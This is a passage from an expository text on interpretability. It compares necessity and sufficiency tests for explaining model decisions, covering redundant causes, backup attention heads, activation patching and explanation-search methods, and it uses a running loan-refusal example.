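Ben's low income seems to have no effect when the rival is his large loan, because his default and short history remain in every run. When the rival is his recent default, removing both conditions removes both of the lender's grounds and changes the decision, which shows that his low income is a redundant cause. A result of 1, 1, 1, 1 is therefore a reason to try another rival. Ben's front door would not appear redundant with any rival, because changing the door never changes the decision.

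R can be redundant in this test even if it could not produce the output with nothing else present. Ben's low income would not get him refused by itself, and it can replace his recent default only because the large loan and short history stay in place in all four runs.

Occasionally, removing R makes the output disappear, but removing Q as well brings it back. In that case, Q was working against the output. Suppose a model gives a positive label to a review that calls a film "superbly acted but painfully dull". Deleting "superbly acted" might turn the label negative, and deleting "painfully dull" as well might turn it positive again.

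If the model gives probabilities, the tester can combine the four runs into one number:

interaction = p(both present) − p(R removed) − p(Q removed) + p(both removed)

With outputs of 1 and 0, the interaction is −1 for redundant causes, +1 for joint causes and 0 if only one of the two matters. It is also 0 if R and Q each add a fixed amount to the probability. In the invented review that praised the script and music as well as the acting, R is "superbly acted" and Q is the rest of the review. The model gave a blank review a 0.10 probability of being positive, so the interaction is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.93 + 0.10 = −0.78, which indicates strong redundancy.

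The run that removes both the stated reason and its rival is often the hardest to carry out. It removes the most content, so it is the most likely to produce an off-distribution input. Sometimes the rival cannot be removed, for example because it is a fact the model remembers or a sentence the model keeps rewriting after the tester deletes it. The tester then cannot rule out redundancy and should not conclude that the stated reason did nothing.

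### Two programs with the same outputs

Suppose the lender could be using either of two programs. One checks both pairs of conditions and refuses the applicant if at least one pair is met. The other checks income and loan size first and, if both count against the applicant, refuses without checking anything else.

Both programs give 1, 1, 1, 0 for Ben, and they agree on every other application. But in the program that checks everything, both pairs contributed to his refusal, which is overdetermination. In the program that stops early, his default and short history played no part, which is preemption. Tests that only change inputs and compare decisions therefore can't distinguish the two programs. A log of the checks would, and precise timing of each decision might.

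The difference hardly matters to Ben, who has to fix something in each pair to get a loan. But it matters for faithfulness, because if the program stops early, a letter that cites his default and short history gives a reason the program never checked.

### How law and philosophy treat redundant causes

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, shows that this test fails when Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Bob would have died from either dose alone, so the test counts neither as a cause, though clearly both women poisoned him. Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but it misses some causes. The removal test has the same logic, so passing it is strong evidence that a reason mattered,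 while failing it is only weak evidence that the reason did not.

The philosopher David Lewis's definition of redundant causes matches the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0. In the passage that Gatto and Campbell quote, two events both occur. The effect would have followed either one alone, but it would not have occurred if neither event had happened. The definition covers both overdetermination and preemption.

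Lewis also identified the actual cause in many cases of preemption by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. In the program that stops early, the first check sends a signal to refuse Ben because of his low income and large loan. Once that signal is sent, the second check will not run, so blocking the signal would prevent the refusal. The chain therefore leads from the refusal back to the income and the loan. On this view, an explanation should trace the steps inside the program. But if both checks run, blocking either signal leaves the other, so no such chain connects either pair of facts to the refusal.

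Tracing a chain of dependence can also identify the wrong cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells an example by philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. This is close to Mackie's INUS condition. Jane's and Julie's lethal doses both pass because each is sufficient by itself. All four of Ben's conditions pass, but his front door does not. An explanation based on this test would naturally list every complete ground for the refusal, which here means both pairs. However, it would list both pairs even for the program that stops early,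 unless the sufficient set has to include the checks that the program actually ran.

Critics also dispute how the NESS test treats partial contributions. If Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one, only Julie is a cause, because Jane's half is not a necessary part of any sufficient set. Dyrkolbotn points out that the verdict would be the same if Jane had given 99 per cent of a lethal dose, which few people would accept. The same problem could arise with a lender that adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 100 or more. If Ben has 100 points for his default and 99 for his low income, the test does not count his income as a cause of the refusal.

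The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another approach, which is to hold some of the other factors fixed while testing for dependence. In Halpern's latest version, a set of factors is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome actually happened.
2. Changing the factors in the set would prevent the outcome, possibly while holding some other factors at their actual values.
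3. No smaller part of the set would do.

Holding facts fixed can separate preemption from overdetermination. In the program that stops early, the second check did not run. If we hold that fact fixed and give Ben an adequate income, he is not refused, so his low income is a cause. His default is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference while the first check still refuses him. If both checks ran, the second also found a ground for refusal, and holding that fixed leaves Ben refused whatever his income. The smallest sets of conditions whose change would prevent the refusal then take one condition from each pair, such as "low income and recent default". Such a set is useful advice for Ben but is not one of the lender's grounds.

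The two earlier versions, which Halpern and Pearl wrote together, also let the tester set some other factors to values they did not have. We could give Ben a clean record and then check whether his refusal depends on his income and loan. It does, so they count as a cause. This is the comparison between the run with Q removed and the run with both removed.

Jane's half dose counts as a cause in the earlier versions but not in the latest. Dyrkolbotn objects that in the latest version, whether Jane is a cause depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie could have given nothing, changing Julie's dose alone would have saved Bob, so Jane is not a cause. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both doses, so Jane is part of the cause. Testers of AI models face the same problem when they choose a replacement value. A low income could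 count as part of the cause if they replace a default with a late payment, but not if they replace it with a clean record.

Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption", under which we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, likewise holds that when two causes overdetermine an outcome, both play a causal role, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. In Ben's case, the explanation would name both pairs unless a log or similar evidence shows that the program skipped one. That seems a sensible default for an AI explanation, although it risks listing a reason that the model never used.

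### Backup components

Inside a language model, the possible causes are its components. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each word separately. Their outputs add up to a running total, which determines the next token. To learn what a component does, researchers often run a removal test by *ablating* it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on another text.

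Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, neither rock is necessary to break it. Similarly, two neurons may both activate a third whose output levels off, so removing either one has little effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is a preempted cause, which would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers. Mueller classifies the backup components found in language models as preempted causes.

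The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified *name mover heads* that copy the right name to the output. Other heads do not normally copy the name but take over if researchers disable the name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well backup heads take over from the main name movers. The model normally scored "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Removing the three main name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each separately, as we would expect if each can partly replace the other.

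Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which is Halpern's method applied to a network. The lead fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response had been supporting the answer.

Backups also appear in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that had been proposed as the source of such self-repair.

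McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acted in the intact model or the one that compensates when the first is ablated. They suggest that Halpern's framework may help. The framework supports identifying the component that acted as responsible, if the backup was inactive in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of individual components in the intact model. Their method ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows after they remove the main heads. This requires all four runs, with the main heads as Q. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads,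 matched for the damage they did, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait to take over. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the answer. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how the contributions of other parts changed.

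The response of a part that switches on in an emergency should stay constant until the signal falls below some level. Instead, 68 of the 81 parts responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a part's range. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts *counterweights*. They already push against the signal in the intact model, and they push less when it weakens. Seven of the ten heads the team could test in GPT-2 small's name task behaved the same way.

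If a counterweight only stops opposing the output, nothing has replaced the missing component. A tester can check this by removing the suspected backup as well. The output should get worse if the backup had taken over, but change little if it had only stopped opposing the output. The large joint effect that Gong and colleagues found suggests a real takeover in the name task. The two accounts are partly compatible, because many of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights begin to support the answer once the signal is weak or reversed enough. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both changes in the model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads fell towards zero.

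Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question at a single point in the text, so the straight-line relationships they found may not hold for longer answers. But if they are right, preemption inside a model is often a matter of degree, so the example of a second rock that never reaches the bottle is too simple.

### Removing a component and restoring it

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by breaking the model's behaviour and seeing which component restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test removal, which they call *noising*, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations copied from the Louvre run and checks whether the model stops answering "Rome". To test restoration, or *denoising*, the researcher runs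 the Louvre prompt with activations copied from the Colosseum run and checks whether the model answers "Rome".

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If components A and B both feed into the answer, the two methods find different things:

| How A and B produce the answer | Noising one at a time | Denoising one at a time |
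|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | Finds A and B | Finds neither |
| Either is enough | Finds neither | Finds A and B |

This is because noising A leaves B working, which preserves the answer if the two are redundant, while denoising A leaves B broken, which prevents the answer if it needs both. Of the four runs, noising starts from the one with everything present, and denoising starts from the one with everything removed.

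Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads as a case where either component is enough. But denoising should not reveal a backup that was inactive in the normal run, because the activations copied from that run would not carry the answer. Researchers can therefore distinguish overdetermination from preemption when removing either component alone changes nothing. If restoring either one brings the answer back, both were carrying it. If only one does, the other was probably a backup.

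Restoring a late component can give a misleading result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head carries the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron recognises the combination and outputs "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head was necessary in the original run, because the neuron's restored activation already reflects the head's output.

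Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect found by noising equals the effect found by denoising plus the interaction. This is the same interaction as in the four runs, with Q standing for everything that bypasses the component. In GPT-2 small's name task, restoring the most important name mover head raised the score for the right name by 2.575, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.294. The interaction was therefore −2.281, a sign of heavy redundancy. By contrast, removing the heads that detect repeated names did damage, but restoring them alone had almost no effect because they depend on other heads.

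A negative interaction does not show which other component is the replacement, so the tester still has to run the four conditions on the particular pair. For example, three heads that earlier work had labelled as backups had negative interactions with the rest of the model, but removing the main name movers hardly changed their effect. The same removal increased the effect of a fourth labelled backup from 0.05 to 0.31.

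### Overdetermination in language models

In 2024 Mueller wrote that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Several components may contribute to the same answer, but Mueller expected that their effects would usually add up, so removing any one would make a measurable difference.

Since then, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have come closest to a demonstration, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They sorted connections between the components of GPT-2 small by which method found them. Connections found only by noising formed "AND gates", those found only by denoising formed "OR gates", and those found by both formed "ADDER gates", in which the connections' effects add up. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output. In the name task, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely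 from components with the same function, as if they were interchangeable.

Since denoising found these connections, they were probably carrying the signal in the normal run, which suggests overdetermination rather than inactive backups. But Chen and colleagues had both searches return about the same number of connections, so the numbers of AND and OR connections would have been about equal for any model. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates, which fits Mueller's expectation.

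These studies provide fair evidence of overdetermination between connections in one small, old model, but they do not establish it in a large one. Vaidyanathan, Mueller and colleagues wrote in June 2026 only that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent".

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes on the grounds that nobody can test every combination of components. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed causes would not be a random sample and researchers would get a biased picture of the model. Mueller recommends both ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not, which requires fewer tests than trying every combination.

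More varied inputs also help. One neuron might respond to geography and another to politics, and both might help the model name a country. They would look redundant on a narrow set of questions, but their effects would differ on other questions. Similarly, in the lender example, applicants like Ana, who have only one of the two grounds for refusal, show whether that ground can lead to refusal by itself.

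The other objection is that the rock-and-bottle example is all-or-nothing, whereas a network's outputs vary by degrees, so removing a partly redundant cause should still have a detectable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly say that if backups restore 70 per cent of a component's effect, the remaining 30 per cent is usually still visible.

Mueller answers that several components can still have nearly the same effect, and that researchers usually turn their measurements back into a yes or no by keeping only components above a threshold. Results on the name task support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, where the accepted circuit has 26. Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so keeping only the top 26 by noising would have excluded at least one of them.

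## Searching for sets of reasons that pass both tests

Ben's four conditions are the lender's only reasons for refusing him, but each fails both tests on its own. A tester will find the grounds for the refusal by testing sets of conditions, and the lending rule is short enough to list every set that matters.

### Two sufficient sets and four removal sets

A *minimal sufficient set* guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of it does. Ben's application contains two:

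- low income and large loan
- recent default and short credit history

A *minimal removal set* can reverse the output if its members change while everything else stays the same, and no smaller part of it can. Ben has four:

- low income and recent default
- low income and short credit history
- large loan and recent default
- large loan and short credit history

Each of the four removal sets, which Darwiche and Ji call necessary reasons, contains one condition from each sufficient pair, because any pair left intact would still get Ben refused. Each sufficient pair also shares a condition with all four removal sets, though no single condition appears in all four.

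*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that this duality holds for any model that can be written in logic. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every removal set, and the minimal removal sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient set. The argument about the untouched pair proves one half of this. For the other half, suppose a set takes at least one member from every sufficient set. The features outside the set then contain no complete sufficient set, so holding them fixed doesn't guarantee the output, and some change to the features inside the set will reverse the decision. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on finding the faulty parts of a system.

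A tester who has all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other kind without running the model again. If a removal set contains only one feature, that feature must belong to every sufficient set, as the entrance exam did in Greg's college admission.

Real models can have many more sets. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models built from many small decision trees, using six datasets. Applicants in the German credit data had an average of 59.2 minimal sufficient sets and 66.8 minimal removal sets each, while borrowers in another loan dataset averaged 1.8 and 2.0. Depending on the dataset, sufficient sets averaged 1.9 to 7.5 features and removal sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6. The search took about 17 seconds per applicant in the German data, and the slowest case in any dataset took 193 seconds.

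The theorem covers a change to any other output, not to a specific one. This makes no difference for Ben, because his case has only two possible outputs, refusal and approval. But if a client asks why a model recommended one of 13 advisors rather than another specific advisor, answering requires a separate search.

### When a fixed replacement breaks the link

The duality also requires a sufficient set to preserve the model's output whatever values the other features take. A retention test usually tries only one replacement for those features, so the duality can fail for sets that pass the test.

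An example from Watson and colleagues shows this, though they use it for another purpose. A classifier gave a negative label to the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", a review with its common words taken out. The researchers replaced words with a marker for an unknown word. Keeping only "choose", or only "even", preserved the negative label. Replacing only "paul" made the label positive, although "choose" and "even" were still there. So "paul" is a removal set that shares no word with either sufficient set. "Choose" was enough when every other word was replaced, but not when only "paul" was.

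Image classifiers behave the same way. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small group of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 further pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient sets and removal sets always overlap if the classifier is *monotonic*, meaning that restoring more of the original input never undoes the original label. The lending rule is monotonic for Ben, since restoring another of his four conditions can't get him approved.

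### Equal credit under different rules

Another way to look for Ben's conditions is to use an importance score. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, gives each of his four conditions exactly one quarter. When the conditions are added one at a time to a harmless application, one of them changes the decision from approval to refusal. A condition's Shapley value is the share of possible orders in which it makes that change. The four conditions play symmetrical parts in the rule, so each has the same share.

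The Shapley values would also be one quarter each if the lender refused only people with all four conditions, or if it refused anyone with at least one. Each condition would pass the removal test under the first rule and the retention test under the second. The scores correctly show that all four conditions mattered, but they don't show how the conditions combine.

Watson and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds to the sufficiency of the sets it joins. They propose reporting the sets themselves instead of this average.

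### Sufficiency as precision and necessity as recall

Watson and colleagues treat a reason as if it were a test for the outcome, and borrow two measures from the evaluation of such tests. *Precision* is the share of positive results that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the test finds. For a reason c and an outcome y,

sufficiency = P(outcome is y, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that the outcome is y)

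Suppose a tester makes 16 versions of Ben's application, one for every combination of his four conditions being present or absent. The lender refuses seven of them. Counting gives:

| Reason | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and large loan | 4/4 = 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Low income and recent default | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Low income | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Either of the two sufficient pairs | 7/7 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 |

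Necessity here is the share of the lender's refusals in which a reason is present, which differs from what the removal test measures. "Low income and recent default" passes the removal test for Ben but has the lowest necessity in the table, because it is present in only three of the seven refusals. The measure can therefore show that a letter citing only the first pair leaves out another way applicants are refused.

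The search method, called LENS, works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a source of comparison cases, a minimum sufficiency and an order of preference, such as fewer conditions first.
2. LENS goes through the candidate sets in that order and estimates the sufficiency of each from sampled cases.
3. It keeps every set that reaches the minimum, and skips any larger set that contains one it has already kept.
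4. It reports the sets along with their cumulative necessity, which is the share of cases with the outcome that at least one of them covers.

With a minimum sufficiency of 0.9, LENS would return Ben's two sufficient pairs and a cumulative necessity of 1. With a minimum of 0.6, it would return the four single conditions instead, since each has a sufficiency of 0.63. The cumulative necessity would still be 1, so a reader needs to know the minimum to interpret the list.

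Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors, an earlier method that returns a single sufficient rule. The rule from Anchors fell short of the minimum sufficiency of 0.9 for 14 of 100 German credit applicants, while LENS always reached it. This is not surprising, because Anchors had a setting that tolerates some failures and LENS checks every candidate. LENS's sets also scored higher for sufficiency than the top features from SHAP, at every size from one to nine features. But the researchers chose the LENS sets by this same score, which SHAP does not try to maximise.

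### A weighted mixture of the two criteria

LENS ranks sets by sufficiency and uses necessity only to describe the result. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* instead searches for one small set that does well on both. The method looks for the set, up to a chosen size, with the lowest value of

α × |f(x) − A| + (1 − α) × |B − C|

where f(x) is the original output, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and A, B and C are the average outputs when the tester redraws everything but the set, only the set, and everything. The first term is the sufficiency error and the second is the necessity error. At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity counts. A low total limits both errors. If α is 0.5 and the total is 0.05, neither error can be more than 0.10.

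Suppose that in Ben's case the tester always redraws harmless values, and that a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If the set can have only two members, the total is 1 − α for "low income and large loan" and α for "low income and recent default". The method therefore chooses a sufficient pair if α is above 0.5 and a removal pair if it is below. If the set can have three members, any three of Ben's conditions give a total of zero, whatever the value of α.

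The paper proves a general version of this. Suppose a sufficient set stays sufficient, and a necessary set stays necessary, when more features are added. If the errors they allow are small enough, the two sets must overlap, and some set meets both criteria with at least as many members as the larger of the two but fewer than their combined total. Ben has two pairs, so by the theorem some set of two or three features meets both criteria, and he needs three. If the sufficient set lies inside the necessary one, the necessary set meets both criteria.

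The researchers tried the method on a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. Sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because one area was enough for the model's output. Necessary sets covered at least part of every area. Explanations from four established methods, including one based on SHAP, were often sufficient, but none of the methods found small necessary sets.

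A set can be necessary by this definition and still fail the removal test, as in the example of the branch that refuses most applicants. In one scan with bleeding on both sides, masking the necessary set lowered the model's output to about 0.64, its output for an average scan. That drop met the definition, but if the model reports bleeding whenever its output is above 0.5, it would still have reported bleeding after the masking.

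A second experiment, on photographs of smiling people, shows how the replacement can create redundancy. The mouth alone was sufficient for the classifier to report a smile. To test whether it was also necessary, the researchers removed it and had another model fill in the gap from the rest of the face. That model kept drawing a smile, presumably because it could infer one from the eyes and dimples, so the classifier still reported a smile. The necessary set therefore had to include the eyes and dimples as well. This shows that those features carry information about smiling, but the classifier may have used only the newly drawn mouth.

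### Scores from counterfactual examples

Another approach uses programs that search for *counterfactual examples*, which are altered inputs that get a different output. Mothilal and Tan restrict which features such a program may change:

necessity = share of requested examples found when only the tested features may change

sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when the tested features stay fixed

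Ben's low income scores 0 for necessity, because changing it alone never gets him approved, and 0 for sufficiency, because other changes can get him approved while his income stays the same. "Low income and large loan" also scores 0 for necessity, but it scores 1 for sufficiency because no change to the rest of the application can get him approved.

Using these scores, Mothilal and Tan found that the top features from LIME and SHAP are often neither necessary nor sufficient. They tested the top three features on 200 inputs from each of three datasets. In the German credit data, none of the top features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. Sufficiency was close to zero in the German credit and income data. In the third dataset, from the lender LendingClub, LIME ranked the loan grade assigned by the company first for 98 per cent of inputs. Even this feature had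 a sufficiency below 20 per cent with one of the two search programs.

These numbers depend on the search as well as the model. The researchers asked for up to eight different examples per input. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can give only one example. With eight requested, the feature's necessity can't be more than one eighth, even if changing it always reverses the decision. A weak search program can also make a feature look sufficient by missing examples that exist. Mothilal and Tan saw this with LendingClub, where one program had trouble finding several different examples and measured sufficiency rose.

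### One probability for both tests

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, combine the criteria in a method called FANS. It adapts PNS, the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. The cause here is the tester's edit, and the effect is a change in the prediction, so PN and PS have unusual meanings:

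- PN starts from inputs where altering the chosen features changes the prediction. It is the share of these where altering the other features instead would leave the prediction unchanged.
- PS starts from inputs where altering the other features leaves the prediction unchanged. It is the share of these where altering the chosen features instead would change it.

PN is the probability that the chosen features pass a kind of retention test, given that they pass a kind of removal test, and PS is the same with the two tests swapped. FANS multiplies each probability by how often its condition holds and adds the results.

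To calculate the score, FANS samples real inputs, giving more weight to those that resemble the one under study and fit the starting situation. It then makes the opposite edit to each and counts how many predictions change. FANS uses a gradient-based method to search for the set of features with the highest score.

On three image datasets, FANS had 26 to 47 per cent lower infidelity than the next best method. The researchers also tested it on networks of linked items, where they reported separate results for removing and keeping features. In Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, removing the features FANS had chosen changed 76 per cent of predictions, compared with 52 per cent for the next best method. Keeping only those features never changed a prediction.

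FANS did less well on an artificial network where the researchers knew which features were correct. It scored 0.58 for recovering them, behind two other methods at 0.62 and 0.60. A method can therefore lead on the removal and retention scores without being the best at finding the correct features.

### The cost of searching

Twenty features have more than a million possible subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. LENS estimates sufficiency for each candidate in turn, which is practical for a short application form but not for the pixels of an image. Watson and colleagues reply that people could not use such long explanations, and recommend grouping the input into larger units. For a spam filter, they grouped each email into about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. This makes the search possible, but it can't show which word in the subject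 line mattered.

The number of correct answers can also grow very quickly. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs. An applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, because any 10 signs are enough for a refusal. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) that the number can grow at the same rate for explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole, if those explanations need to hold only with a given probability.

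A tester might choose the smallest set, although finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known method can do it quickly for every large tree. Finding the smallest removal set is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network.

A set that is minimal but not necessarily the smallest is often easier to find. The tester starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as the rest are still sufficient. This works if "sufficient" means that the output never changes. Bassan and colleagues explain that it can fail for a single prediction if the output only has to stay the same with, say, 90 per cent probability. Dropping either of two features might then bring the probability below 90 per cent, while dropping both would not. For example, removing either "not" or "bad" from "a fine film, not bad" might mislead a classifier,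 while removing both would not. The search would stop too early and keep both words unnecessarily. The same search works for explanations of a model's average behaviour over a dataset, but such an explanation can't be used to verify the reason in Ben's letter.

For images, Kelly and Chockler use a shortcut. They rank the pixels by estimated influence, then copy them in that order onto a blank image while deleting them from the original. They stop when the model gives the new image the original label and no longer gives that label to the altered original. The copied pixels then pass both tests. They call a minimal set of such pixels a *complete explanation*, which the shortcut only approximates. The shortcut took about six seconds per image on one standard model.

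Sets that pass both tests can be too large to be useful, since highlighting most of an image explains very little. Sufficient sets covered about 4 per cent of an image on average, while sets that passed both tests and also restored the model's original confidence covered about 53 per cent. In a photograph of a washbasin, the model gave the right label from a tiny sufficient set, but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Matching the original confidence took 82 per cent of the image.

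Large sets can still be useful to a program. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, take pixel values from sufficient and complete explanations of scans that a model classified as diseased. They insert these values into a similar scan that the model classified as healthy, and look for a small change that reverses the classification. An auditor can then see whether the model responds to something that looks like disease.

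### Whether a combined score settles the conflict

The argument for a combined score is that each criterion alone allows a poor explanation. A sufficient set can leave out most of the bleeding in a brain scan, and a removal set can consist of two facts about Ben that would never be enough for the lender to refuse anyone. When Chen and colleagues dropped the sufficiency half of FANS, the chosen features became much worse at preserving predictions. When they dropped the necessity half, removing the chosen features changed far fewer predictions. A search program also needs one quantity to optimise. If it finds a small set that passes both tests, there is no need to choose between the two criteria.

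A problem arises when no small set of reasons passes both tests. The table below compares two combined scores for reasons the lender might give Ben. The first, the mixture, is the weighted error with α = 0.5. The second, the joint score, is a simplified version of FANS that uses only Ben's application and replaces every altered condition with a harmless one.

| Reason | Retention test | Removal test | Mixture (low is good) | Joint score (high is good) |
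|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and large loan | Passes | Fails | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low income and recent default | Fails | Passes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low income, large loan and recent default | Passes | Passes | 0 | 1 |
| Green front door | Fails | Fails | 1 | 0 |

The mixture gives the same score to one of the lender's actual grounds and to a pair of conditions that only shows how to avoid refusal. Changing the weight would separate them, but the result would then reflect the tester's preference. The joint score is worse, because it gives one of the lender's grounds a zero, the same score it gives an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the front door.

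Even with a perfect score, the three-condition set is not a good account of the decision. It contains one complete ground and half of another, without showing which condition belongs to the incomplete ground. Listing the two sufficient pairs separately is more informative because it gives the lender's grounds and, by the duality, the four ways to reverse the refusal.

A combined score is therefore a reasonable guide for a search, but reporting it alone hides the conflict. In Pubmed, a network of medical papers, keeping only the features that FANS chose never changed a prediction, while removing them changed only 43 per cent of predictions. The separate figures suggest that many of the predictions had redundant support.

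## Choosing a criterion for a given use and reporting the result

The reason in Ben's refusal letter, "low income and large loan", passes the retention test and fails the removal test, and more careful measurement will not change either result. Whoever judges the letter has to decide which result counts. They can put necessity first, put sufficiency first, require both, or choose according to how the explanation will be used.

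### Four positions

The case for necessity is that a decision does not depend on something that makes no difference to it. If the lender would have refused Ben anyway, telling him that his income and loan were the reason is misleading. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer explanations that cite necessary causes. Suppose either of two mutations makes a beetle grow long wings at a certain temperature. On Lipton's view, the temperature explains the wings better than either mutation, because only the temperature is necessary.

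A problem with requiring necessity is that the worse an application is, the fewer conditions can explain its refusal. Ana was refused on one ground, and both of its conditions were necessary. Ben was refused on two grounds, so none of his four conditions was necessary. By this standard, a lender with five separate grounds for refusing someone would have no reason to give.

Watson and colleagues consider sufficiency the main quantity of interest in most applications. One argument for this, from Dasgupta and colleagues, is that a property which justifies one prediction should lead to the same prediction wherever it occurs, as the reason in Ben's letter does. The philosopher James Woodward also argued that people prefer causes that produce their effect on their own. For example, a third mutation that lengthened the beetle's wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than the temperature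 combined with one of the other two mutations.

But an explanation can give a sufficient reason and still leave out another. If the lender had another reason for refusing Ben that it preferred not to mention, the letter would still pass the retention test. Watson and colleagues put sufficiency first, but they include sufficiency for the opposite outcome. In their terms, the removal test checks whether removing the reason is sufficient for an approval, so putting sufficiency first doesn't tell a tester which of the two tests to run.

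Requiring both criteria prevents concealment, because when a reason that passes the removal test is removed, no other complete ground remains. In Ben's case, though, this requirement excludes both of the lender's actual grounds, because neither pair passes both tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion depends on the use, because a list of features doesn't amount to a definite claim until someone uses it for something. This view seems the best of the four, provided that the tester justifies the choice and makes it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a lender could pick whichever test its letters pass.

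### Which causes people pick

Lipton's and Woodward's claims are partly about people, so experiments can test them. UC Santa Barbara's *The Psychology of Causality* gives the example of Carl, who asks two colleagues, Alice and Bill, to approve his funding. Both say yes, though Alice's support is more reliable. If Carl needed both approvals, most people say that Bill's caused the funding. If he needed only one, they say that Alice's did, even though neither approval was necessary in that case.

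Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested this pattern in two experiments with 480 recruits each. In one story, Billy and Suzy are both in a room when a motion detector goes off. The detector needs either two people or only one, and Billy is either supposed to be there or not. Other stories in the first experiment also varied whether Billy broke a rule, and the second experiment varied how likely an event was. Participants rated their agreement that Billy, or the event, caused the outcome, from 1 to 7:

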